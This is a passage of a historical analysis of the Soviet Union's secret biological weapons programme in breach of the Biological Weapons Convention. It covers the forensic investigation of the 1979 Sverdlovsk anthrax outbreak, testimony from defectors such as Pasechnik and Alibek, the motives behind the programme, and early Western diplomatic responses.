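After a violation comes to light, a new or reformed government may want other states to trust it again. Promises do little to persuade them, because a state that planned to keep cheating would make the same promises. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate than exploit the other side's cooperation. Each state is unsure whether the other is trustworthy, and it will cooperate only if it thinks this is likely enough. Suppose a state would gain 3 from successful cooperation and lose 6 from being exploited. It should then cooperate only if it believes there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other state is trustworthy. Discovering that the other state has cheated can lower its estimate far below that.

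Kydd's remedy is the costly signal, a step that a trustworthy state is willing to take and an untrustworthy one is not. The step must be a greater sacrifice for the untrustworthy state, such as giving up forces that are useful mainly for attack. If the sacrifice were equal, a state that intends to exploit others might make it too, because it has at least as much to gain from their trust. Kydd's leading case is Gorbachev, whose withdrawal from Afghanistan and unilateral cuts in Soviet forces in Europe did more to reassure the West than earlier Soviet declarations of peaceful intent.

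The obvious way for a government to signal that it has ended a biological weapons programme is to open the laboratories and account for past work. A government that was still cheating would be reluctant to do this, since visitors might find what it was hiding. But the transparency–security trade-off applies here too. An honest government may have other secrets in the same buildings, or may fear the embarrassment of a full account. If it refuses, others cannot tell whether it is still cheating. If it opens only some of its sites, the signal is weak, because a cheat could do the same and hide its weapons work in the rest.

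Kydd's argument concerns what the accused can do to restore confidence, but the accuser also has to decide what to do. Two articles by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) and *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), explain why a government that has detected cheating may prefer to say nothing. Publishing the evidence may reveal how the government got it. The cheat can then move the equipment, change its codes or look for the spy, making the accuser less likely to notice the next violation and so lowering τ in the closed-deal condition.

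Disclosure can also weaken other states' reasons to comply. Some may be keeping the agreement only because they think their rivals are keeping it. If they learn that a major power has been cheating, they may start their own programmes. A government that wants to preserve the agreement may therefore keep quiet about a violation and deal with the violator in private. But other states then cannot help put pressure on the violator, because they do not know about the violation.

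This makes silence hard to interpret. A government that makes no accusation may know nothing, or it may know a great deal and be protecting a source. If it makes a vague accusation, outsiders may think its evidence is weak when it is strong but too sensitive to reveal.

Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation can ease the dilemma if it can receive intelligence in confidence, check it and report its own findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency can do this for nuclear programmes, but the BWC created no such body. A state with secret evidence of Soviet cheating could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, would have been among the first to read the evidence.

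## Physical and medical evidence from the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

The main physical evidence about the Soviet programme came from an accident. In early April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow, began falling ill with fever and difficulty breathing. Many died within days. They had anthrax, a bacterial disease of grazing animals that people sometimes catch by handling infected carcasses or, more rarely, by eating infected meat or breathing in the bacteria. A military microbiology laboratory, Compound 19, stood in the same part of the city. The Soviet government blamed infected meat and the US government blamed the laboratory, and it took outsiders about thirteen years to establish which was right.

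### What outsiders knew, and when

The news reached the West through Russian émigrés. In October 1979 a Russian-language paper in Frankfurt printed a brief report of a major germ accident. In January 1980 the émigré magazine *Possev* gave the place and month, blamed an explosion at a military site and put the death toll at about a thousand. The anonymous author said the account was pieced together from rumours. A month later the West German tabloid *Bild Zeitung* cited a Western intelligence agency as saying that the site was a germ bomb factory.

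*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton 2001), a collection of declassified documents, shows that US intelligence grew more confident within months that a weapons accident had caused the outbreak. In October 1979 the CIA had an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths and regarded a weapons accident as only one possible explanation. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. In a 1980 memorandum, the CIA called the evidence of an accident with a weapons agent circumstantial but "compelling".

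When Washington asked for an explanation that March, Moscow replied that people had eaten meat from sick animals, sold in breach of veterinary rules. The doctors who had dealt with the outbreak later gave a full account, which Meselson (1988) relates in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They said that fodder was short that winter, so a meat plant outside the city sold farmers a feed supplement made from slaughterhouse bones. The plant had not properly sterilised one 29-ton batch, which went on sale on 25 March. Animals began to fall ill four days later, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat privately. The doctors counted 96 human cases. Of the 79 patients with intestinal anthrax, 64 died. The other 17 patients had anthrax of the skin and survived.

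The two explanations led to different expectations:

| | Tainted meat | Release from Compound 19 |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the victims were** | Wherever people bought or ate the meat | In a strip downwind of the laboratory |
| **How they died** | From an infection that began in the gut | From an infection that began in the chest |
| **How long new cases appeared** | As long as people went on eating the meat | About a week, on the medical opinion of the time |
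| **Which animals died** | Those given the feed, before any people fell ill | Those downwind, at about the same time as the people |

People went on dying for well over a month, which was hard to explain by an airborne release alone. US analysts therefore proposed that the first victims had breathed in the bacteria and that later ones had eaten meat from cattle contaminated by the same release. This accounted for the length of the outbreak, but it also made the American theory harder to test, because deaths from meat were now consistent with it too.

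### Why good scientists believed the meat account

In 1980 the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical. If some victims had eaten contaminated meat, there should have been intestinal cases, but the intelligence reports, mostly second-hand, contained no evidence of any. An American professor who had been working in Sverdlovsk in the spring of the outbreak had also noticed nothing unusual. This was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because the professor arrived in mid-April, when about three-quarters of the patients were already in hospital by the Soviet doctors' count.

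In August 1986 Meselson met four of the doctors in Moscow. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986), his notes from the meetings, records that they gave him daily admissions, the patients' ages, warning leaflets from April 1979 and a signed official report, and showed him autopsy photographs. Their account also had precedents. The doctors cited 156 outbreaks among animals in the Sverdlovsk region since 1949, and in 1927 infected sausage had reportedly killed 27 people in another Russian city. Contaminated bone meal had caused outbreaks among pigs in the United States. Symptoms alone could not establish how the victims were infected, because anthrax looks much the same in a patient whether it began in the lungs or in the gut.

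*Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance*, a memo found among the papers of the biologist Joshua Lederberg, records the impressions of an American scientist who heard the Soviet case in Moscow that October. Like Meselson, the scientist found the Soviet account credible, judging it "very likely to be true" and dismissing most of the émigré testimony as hearsay. But the scientist also thought the outbreak was a distraction from the real question, which was whether the Soviet Union was doing secret military work on biological weapons, and advised the United States to keep pressing Moscow on that question and stop citing the outbreak as important evidence. The Soviet explanation that contaminated meat caused the outbreak was wrong, but the scientist was right that the cause of the outbreak and the existence of a secret weapons program were separate questions.

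Scientists also had reason to doubt the US accusation about Sverdlovsk if they had watched another from the same agencies collapse. The Reagan administration had charged that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were attacking people with a toxin known as "yellow rain". Meselson had helped to show that the samples were bee droppings, as Wade (1994) recounts in *Method & Madness*.

Some of the American evidence on Sverdlovsk was wrong. The 1980 CIA memorandum relied partly on reports that the Soviet authorities had responded to the outbreak almost entirely with military forces and had concealed what the disease was. Investigators later found that civilians had run the medical response, and that newspapers and posters had warned residents about anthrax. The clean-up was ambiguous evidence about the source of the outbreak. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, which makes most sense if something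 had fallen from the air, but teams at roadblocks also confiscated and burned uninspected meat.

Two details in Meselson's 1986 notes look more important now than they did then. The first is that no two patients came from the same household, which is odd if families were sharing infected meat. In 1988 the doctors said that families saved scarce meat for the adult doing the heaviest work. They offered this to explain why only one child had fallen ill, but it might also explain why no household had more than one case. The second is that autopsy photographs showed blackened lymph nodes around the lungs as well as the intestines, though the doctors stressed that the lungs themselves looked undamaged.

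The larger weakness was that nearly all this evidence came from employees of the accused government. The figures, photographs and laboratory results were consistent with one another, but no outsider had examined a body, chosen a witness or tested a sample. After three of the Soviet physicians presented their account in the United States in April 1988, Meselson still called it "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. He told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation, and he kept asking for an independent on-site study. The CIA correctly dismissed the new version as a continuing deception.

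### The investigation on the spot

Meselson had been asking for access since 1983, but he got it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, had become president of Russia. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) describes a 14-day visit in June 1992 by a team that included a sociologist, a veterinary scientist and a pathologist. Some of the team returned in August 1993. One member, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated patients in 1979 and helped present the meat account to Meselson in 1986, and she later co-authored the two studies that refuted it.

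The first study examined how the victims had died, using notes and preserved tissue that had survived from 42 of them. Two of the researchers, the local pathologists Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had taken part in the autopsies in 1979. In *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*, Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993) found severe damage to the lymph nodes that drain the lungs in all 42 victims, but damage to the corresponding nodes of the gut in only nine. Thirty-nine also had bleeding in the wall of the stomach or intestines, which helps to explain why photographs of diseased intestines had impressed foreign audiences. The pathologists concluded that the bacteria had entered through the lungs and reached the gut through the blood. There were no good studies of intestinal anthrax for comparison, so they based this conclusion on the overall pattern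 of damage.

The autopsies showed that the bacteria had been in the air but not where they had come from. To trace the source, investigators needed to know where each victim had been, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, rebuilt the missing information using a list of 68 dead, with addresses, that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their families. The team checked the list against gravestones, the pathologists' notes and hospital lists. It also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their relatives, to find out where the patients had worked and spent their time before they fell ill.

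The study counted 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. This is close to the Soviet figure of 64 deaths and far below the thousand reported in the émigré press. The team also inspected 66 grave markers in the cemetery section reserved for anthrax victims, which supports the lower figure. But *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats the true toll as unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, and it cites witnesses who put the toll at about 105.

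Meselson and colleagues mapped where 66 patients, living and dead, had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Of the other six patients, three had jobs that might have taken them into the strip, such as driving a truck.

The team dated the release using five men who lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended classes for military reservists at an army base beside Compound 19. The classes began on Monday, 2 April, and the men went home each evening. If they were infected at the base, the release happened between that Monday and 4 April, when the first recorded patient fell ill. According to weather records from the city's airport, 2 April was the only day in this interval when the wind blew along the line of the strip. It blew from the north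 for most of that day, and such winds were rare for the rest of the month.

The team identified six villages where livestock had died, all along a southward continuation of the same strip, the farthest 50 km from Compound 19. Official documents recorded the loss of seven sheep and a cow in that village, beginning on 5 April. The Soviet doctors had said that animals fell ill in late March, before any people did. Meselson and colleagues found documents mentioning a sheep slaughtered on 28 March, but no confirmed case of animal anthrax before 5 April.

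The length of the outbreak no longer counted against an airborne release either. The estimate that inhaled anthrax develops within a week was based on very few human cases, and older experiments on monkeys had shown that the disease could take many weeks to appear. If everyone in Sverdlovsk had breathed in the bacteria on 2 April, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop. An airborne release could therefore explain the late cases without the second route of infection that the Americans had proposed.

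Meselson and colleagues concluded that the bacteria had escaped from the military laboratory during the day on 2 April, which reversed Meselson's earlier published view. The case is strong because independent kinds of evidence point to the same place and date. The human victims were along the path of that day's wind, and the sick animals were farther along the same line. Contaminated meat could have reached customers in the south of the city, but it would have been a remarkable coincidence for it to produce this pattern.

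None of the 77 patients was younger than 24. The team suggested that older people might be more susceptible, or that few young people had been in the path of the cloud, but it could not explain the pattern with confidence.

### Later studies of preserved tissue

Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues later used genetic methods to test tissue from 11 victims. *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (1998) reports that tissue from all 11 contained the genes that make anthrax dangerous, which confirmed the disease. It also reports signs of at least four different strains, although the Soviet doctors had said in 1986 that the bacteria from the feed, the meat and the patients were all the same.

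A Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, soon argued that the number of strains ruled out a single military accident as the cause. In the same 1998 interview, which Wampler and Blanton reproduce, he said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's own compensation list includes five people who lived in Compound 19. The number of strains is also weak evidence for his argument, because a laboratory could have held several, and nobody outside it knew which ones it had.

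Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed most of the genome from the tissue of two victims. The genome resembled those of strains found in nature and showed no sign of genetic engineering or of selection for drug resistance. They found no mixture of strains in these two victims, but neither had the 1998 study, so a mixture elsewhere in the outbreak remains possible. They take the genome as a sign that the Soviet programme used a natural strain with little alteration, but it is also compatible with vaccine research or a natural outbreak. The map of cases rules out a natural outbreak, and the belief that Compound 19 was a weapons plant comes from other evidence.

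### An accident could not show its purpose

Even after 1994, the outbreak did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty permits work for protective purposes, such as vaccine development, which can also lead to accidents. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a better vaccine in 1979.

Both sides tried to infer the purpose of the work from the amount released. Meselson and colleagues estimated it at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, which might have escaped from defensive research. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had put it as high as 10 kg, which would have pointed to large-scale production. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. But nobody had measured the release, and each estimate depended on assumptions that could not be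 tested with the evidence from Sverdlovsk. Even a reliable figure would not have shown how much the laboratory made.

Wade reasonably asked why Moscow would have gone to such lengths to deceive people about a mere research accident. The elaborate false account did justify more suspicion, and it was good evidence that Moscow had something to hide. It was much weaker evidence of what Moscow was hiding, because a government may also lie about a blunder that killed dozens of its own citizens, and the Soviet government at that time kept even ordinary health statistics secret.

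The long delay occurred mainly because outsiders had no access to the victims' families or to tissue preserved since the original autopsies, in a city that the Soviet government had closed to foreigners. The limits of science had little to do with it. The preserved tissue was the most useful medical evidence, and the wind data came from an archive in Colorado. In April 1980, American diplomats suspected that Moscow might invite the World Health Organization to investigate but keep foreign specialists out of Sverdlovsk. Such an inquiry could well have strengthened the false account, as the talks in Moscow did six years later.

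The United States thus had strong suspicions within a year, but evidence that could persuade a well-informed sceptic emerged only after the fall of the Soviet government, which had been hiding it. Meselson and colleagues ended their 1994 paper by saying that what the laboratory had been doing and what had caused the release were still unknown. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later said that the release happened because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. Finding out what the laboratory had been doing also required witnesses from inside the programme.

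## Testimony about the Soviet programme and why Moscow cheated

Vladimir Pasechnik was the first senior witness from inside the Soviet programme. He had directed one of its main research institutes, in Leningrad, and defected in late October 1989 while attending a scientific conference. He described the network of secret laboratories under the nominally civilian Biopreparat. According to his Irish Times obituary, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, the West treated his information with caution at first because it knew little about him. In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account. Alibek had been deputy director of Biopreparat and had earlier run one of the programme's largest production plants.

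Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from these two men and from colleagues who spoke later. Over about ten years, Leitenberg and another American specialist, Raymond Zilinskas, interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists for a book. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of that book, reports that the official archives are closed and that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme. A few scientists have published memoirs, but the military officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

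A few internal papers are also public. Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, collected documents that are now at Stanford University. Hoffman (2010) presents eight of them in translation in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. The available Central Committee papers on the programme date from 1986 or later, some fifteen years after the decision to cheat. They are also unreliable in places, because officials misled one another. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, sent Gorbachev an account of the programme that Hoffman calls very selective.

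The witnesses agree that the programme was offensive, that the Ministry of Defence controlled it and that Biopreparat concealed a large part of it. Western visits to some of the sites and Yeltsin's 1992 admission supported these points.

Some of Alibek's other claims are doubtful. He described plans in the late 1980s to put biological weapons on intercontinental missiles. According to lecture slides from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, he did not mention these plans when American officials first questioned him, and US intelligence does not believe that the weapon existed. Such a project had begun in the 1970s but stalled. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek also warned that the knowledge had spread to "rogue regimes and terrorist groups", whereas Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, found that virtually none of it had.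 Other witnesses support Alibek's account of how Biopreparat worked, and these disputes do not undermine it.

Nobody at Alibek's or Pasechnik's level could say with authority why the programme existed. The Politburo and the General Staff, the military high command, made the decisions behind it, and Zilinskas says that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about them. The scientists he interviewed could only make educated guesses about how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. Many senior officers probably knew no more than the scientists did. In the early 1990s, American researchers questioned high-level Soviet planners about Cold War strategy, and Zilinskas found that the two resulting volumes never use the words "biology" or "biological".

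### An organisation that looked civilian

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. In the early 1970s the General Staff put a new, much larger programme under a new department, the 15th Directorate. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a similar count of 47 non-military facilities and five military institutes. It also reports Alibek's estimates of the staff, which total about 70,000.

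| Body | Role | Staff, by Alibek's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Ran the programme and had five institutes of its own | About 15,000 |
| Biopreparat | Research, development and standby factories under civilian cover | About 40,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Weapons against crops and livestock | About 10,000 |
| Academy of Sciences | Supporting research | Hundreds |
| Ministry of Health and others | Further research, some of it defensive | No separate figure |

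These estimates are Alibek's alone. Pasechnik's obituary mentions only several thousand scientists and technicians at Biopreparat. That is closer to Alibek's figure for its scientists and engineers, about 9,000, than to his total.

Most staff at Biopreparat institutes were not supposed to know what they were working on. According to the CISSM slides, each institute had two cover stories, called legends. The open legend was that the institute did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. People who needed to know more heard the closed legend, that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only those with an "F clearance" officially knew the truth. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance. Two KGB departments in each institute controlled its records and communications.

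The closed legend was plausible because the Soviet Union also had a real defensive programme. From the 1960s, that programme's lead agency was the anti-plague system, a public health service for dangerous diseases (Zilinskas 2006, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*). The treaty permitted defensive work, so the same cover story would have served for foreign inspectors.

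It is hard to tell how many of the staff believed the legends. Pasechnik said he had been deceived himself. In 1974 the defence ministry offered him a laboratory with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists, supposedly so that Soviet microbiology could compete with the West. He said he understood its real purpose only once it was running, and for a long time did not know the work violated a treaty. Other Biopreparat scientists also said nobody had told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had entered into force but did not print the treaty article that says what is forbidden. But Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said only an infant could have failed to understand what the work was for. Former weapons scientists had a reason to play down what they knew, but the figures from Vector suggest that many employees had at least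 never been told officially.

An inspector who questioned the staff might therefore have heard a false account from people who believed it. Friendly contacts between scientists were no better at exposing the programme. *Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences* records that an American delegation discussed the control of biological weapons with Soviet scientists at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow on 6 October 1989, a few weeks before Pasechnik defected. In an interview quoted by Zilinskas, a later director of the institute said it had been one of the main bodies carrying out three government decrees on "biosecurity". Zilinskas treats this work as part of the weapons programme.

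### Why Moscow cheated

Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of the expansion to the very end of 1971, while Zilinskas says only that the decision came between 1969 and 1971. On either account, the Soviet Union had decided to break the treaty before it signed in April 1972. Events after the signing can help explain why the programme continued, but not why Moscow chose it.

The testimony best supports the explanation that scientists who wanted money found a general who wanted to save his programme, and that political leaders did little to question either. Fear of the United States made the programme easier to justify.

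Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov as the programme's most influential advocate. He was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo in the early 1970s, when Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, particularly in genetics. Pasechnik said that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, arguing that the new biotechnology was vital to national defence. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled it on a physicist's appeal to Stalin in 1938 for a nuclear weapons programme. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum and relied on what friends in the Academy of Sciences told him.

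Ovchinnikov supposedly complained that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal. Ovchinnikov may have been using the army to rebuild a whole field of science, and the government's next orders are better evidence of this than the quotation. A secret order in 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and established Biopreparat, and another in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. But a government that wanted the technology for its own reasons might have issued the same orders.

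Inspections would have weakened this motive more than any other. Ovchinnikov's plan needed secret institutes and relied on the claim that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons. If both sides had expected inspectors, the plan would have been riskier and the claim less convincing. He could instead have asked for a large defensive programme, which the treaty allowed and which would have paid for much of the same equipment.

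Ovchinnikov still had to persuade the soldiers, because Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left military matters largely to them. Ovchinnikov's ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had headed the old biological programme since 1954. In the late 1960s, critics in the defence ministry thought the programme was ineffective, and unnecessary now that the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing. Officials in Washington were reaching much the same conclusion about the American programme. But Smirnov was a powerful defender of the Soviet programme, and genetic engineering let him argue that the weapons' poor record did not show what they could do in future.

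The General Staff was worried about both the United States, which it believed was ahead in strategic weapons, and China, whose troops fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. Many of the scientists interviewed thought China was the intended target. Zilinskas suggests that weapons unknown to an enemy would have appealed to planners as a way to gain a sudden advantage in a major war. Once the United States had given up its biological weapons, the Soviet Union could also hope to be the only superpower that had them.

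These are reasons a planner might have had rather than a documented plan. Leitenberg notes that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, which leaves Europe and China as the possible targets. According to the CISSM slides, the defence ministry was not enthusiastic about the decision. The slides also raise the possibility of an arms programme that had "run amok", with vast research and production but no convincing idea of how to use the results. Secrecy would have made this more likely, since few people knew enough to object.

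A military that wanted a secret advantage would have fought hard to keep inspectors out. Leitenberg says the British draft of the treaty included on-site verification and a ban on research, and that the American and Soviet negotiators removed both. If Washington had insisted on serious inspections in 1971, the most likely result would have been no treaty.

By 1986, however, Moscow was beginning to accept inspections in other fields, and negotiations on a chemical weapons ban had led its leaders to expect on-site visits. Central Committee papers show that the Politburo responded that November by discussing the destruction of the biological stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons, while keeping the rest of the programme. The defence ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated delays, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Earlier inspections would probably have had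 a similar effect, making the most recognisable evidence too dangerous to keep while research continued under the closed legend. That would have been a real gain, since a country without stocks or filling equipment needs longer to prepare an attack.

### Did Moscow believe that the Americans had stopped?

All the former scientists from secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which KGB officers told them that the United States was still making biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. According to the CISSM slides, the officers never produced any evidence. Some listeners found the briefings crude, but others may have believed them.

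The United States tried to show that it had stopped offensive research. In August 1972 a Soviet team of four, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Nicholas Wade, who reported on it for *Science*, noted that the conversion had hardly begun, so the buildings were much as the army had left them. He wondered whether the visitors suspected that offensive research was still going on.

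Moscow had decided to cheat at least seven months before the visit, so the visit cannot explain that decision. But it shows how little a single visit could prove. Suspicious Soviet officials could still argue that Washington had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Touring an empty laboratory could not disprove this, and inspectors could not have searched every university and company in the country.

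The leaders of Soviet intelligence probably knew that the American programme had ended. Zilinskas thinks that they would have seen enough raw intelligence to know this, but that they need not have passed it on. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, habitually exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which helped generals win money for new weapons. Some officials therefore probably did believe that the American programme continued, while others merely found the claim useful. Regular inspections in the United States would have given honest doubters in Moscow something to cite, but would have done little to change the minds of officials who needed the threat to justify their budgets.

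American intelligence gave these officials some help. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret offensive programme continued. Leitenberg says that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and that the operation ended by the middle of that year. "Polyakov's Run" (Garthoff, 2000) is named after Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer working for the Americans, who was one of the channels for the false information. In the article, Garthoff asks whether American intelligence had been too clever.

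The false messages reached Moscow while it was considering the new programme, so they could have influenced the decision. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 history, the messages may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg later interviewed former Soviet officials and senior weapons scientists and concluded that the operation did not affect the decision. None of his informants had heard of it, and the Central Committee papers never mention it.

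His conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The papers begin fifteen years after the decision, and a report from a prized agent in 1970 would have gone to very few people. Still, Ovchinnikov only had to argue that the United States might use the new techniques to start a secret programme, not that it already had one. The operation may have helped Smirnov answer his critics, but nothing found so far suggests that Moscow would have decided differently without it.

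Even if the deception changed nothing, it shows that a country can comply with an unverified agreement and be unable to prove it. The United States was keeping its promise while two of its own agencies spread false evidence that it was not. Inspections might have contradicted that evidence, though a Soviet analyst who trusted the agent could have concluded that the inspectors were looking in the wrong places.

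### What the treaty did to the violator

The treaty clearly gave Moscow some cover. When the Soviet Union ratified it in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons. When American governments later asked about the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the treaty, according to the CISSM slides. Zilinskas adds that NATO countries were poorly prepared to defend against such weapons. A state that cheats while its rivals comply can gain an advantage it would not have in an open arms race.

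But most of this advantage did not come from the treaty. The United States and Britain had renounced the weapons before it existed, so without a treaty the Soviet Union could have had the same monopoly without breaking a promise. The treaty gave other countries a reason to relax, and perhaps made it politically harder for the United States to return to the weapons. These benefits had some value, but less than a comparison of the American and Soviet arsenals in the 1980s would suggest.

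Because Moscow kept the programme secret, it gained less than the programme's size implies. A government cannot deter an enemy with a weapon that it denies having, and Zilinskas lists the loss of any deterrent effect among the drawbacks of the decision. Moscow also could not use the weapon to bargain, as a successful cheat does in Coe and Vaynman's model.

Zilinskas says the biological programme was classified more highly than even the nuclear one, because it was about to become illegal. Officers who did not know the weapons existed could not plan or train to use them. According to the catalogue summary of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012), the Soviet government spent billions of roubles on research that "added nothing to the country's security".

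The treaty was only partly responsible for these burdens, since Moscow hid its biological weapons long before 1972. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that the country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and germs if an enemy used them first. Soviet leaders regarded this as a serious indiscretion, because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons. They might well have kept the later programme secret even without the treaty. But the treaty made it much harder to stop lying, because admitting to the weapons would also have revealed a breach of international law.

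Hoffman's documents show that in January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and offering to exchange some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all earlier statements that the country had never had biological weapons, and Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the wording. Later that year Alibek brought Karpov a false reply to the American and British protest. According to the CISSM slides, Karpov said he knew what Alibek did and that nothing in the reply was true.

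For the same reason, a single defector could do great harm. Pasechnik gave Britain and the United States evidence that the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty for more than fourteen years, at a time when Gorbachev needed Western trust and money. Without the treaty, Pasechnik would only have revealed a secret weapons programme, as many spies and defectors had done before him.

The consequences came too late to deter the people who had chosen to cheat. Brezhnev died in 1982, Smirnov retired in 1985, and Ovchinnikov died in 1988. Gorbachev, who had inherited the programme, had to answer for it.

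## How governments responded to the Soviet violation, 1980 to 1996

American diplomats began asking the Soviet Union about biological weapons in March 1980, before Gorbachev came to power and almost ten years before Pasechnik defected. Over the next sixteen years Western governments tried public accusations, exchanges of information, private protests, visits and finally money. They learned a great deal about the civilian side of the programme, but by 1996 they had not gained access to Russia's military laboratories.

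### The first accusation

On 17 March 1980 the American ambassador in Moscow asked the Soviet foreign ministry about the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was in its last week in Geneva. A State Department spokesman, quoted in Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*, told the press the same week of "disturbing indications" that Moscow might have violated the treaty.

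American officials disagreed about how much they knew. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* went to the diplomats in Moscow and Geneva on 15 March. In it, a committee of analysts found a high probability that the Sverdlovsk facility still had an active weapons programme. The State Department's own analysts agreed that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks, but thought there was too little evidence to conclude that the facility was currently producing weapons.

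Viktor Komplektov, who headed the Soviet foreign ministry's American department, replied on 20 March. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) gives his full statement. He said that the outbreak was natural, so it had "no relationship" to the treaty and the Americans had no basis for raising it. He accused them of inventing a pretext to discredit the treaty while its members were meeting.

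This reply denied the facts and also denied that the Americans had a right to ask, although Article V commits members to consult one another about problems. Komplektov also complained that the ambassador's private remarks had appeared in the press within a day. His complaint was fair, because a government can hardly expect a candid answer to a question it has just publicised. But Moscow lied again in 1990, when the Americans and British kept their questions private.

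The US government rejected the Soviet explanation within days. On 29 March 1980, Beecher reported in *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* that American diplomats planned to seek meetings with senior Soviet biologists and show them some of the intelligence. According to the CIA's *CBW SIG Issues*, the United States approached Moscow six times and never received a satisfactory answer.

The United States never took its case to the Security Council. The Soviet veto was the most obvious obstacle. Even two decades later, the British weapons inspector David Kelly wrote in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by the London research centre VERTIC, that Russia would probably veto an inquiry. A complainant also had to supply evidence, and in 1980 much of what the United States had was secret or second-hand.

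A consultative meeting would have avoided the veto. The 1980 conference agreed that experts from member states could hold such meetings, and the 1986 and 1991 conferences settled how to call one, according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022). But no member used the procedure against Moscow. UnHerd (2022) reports that members have invoked it only twice, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of a biological attack, and in 2022, at Russia's request. By the time Washington and London had a witness who could have made a meeting worthwhile, they were trying to settle the matter quietly.

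### Yellow rain

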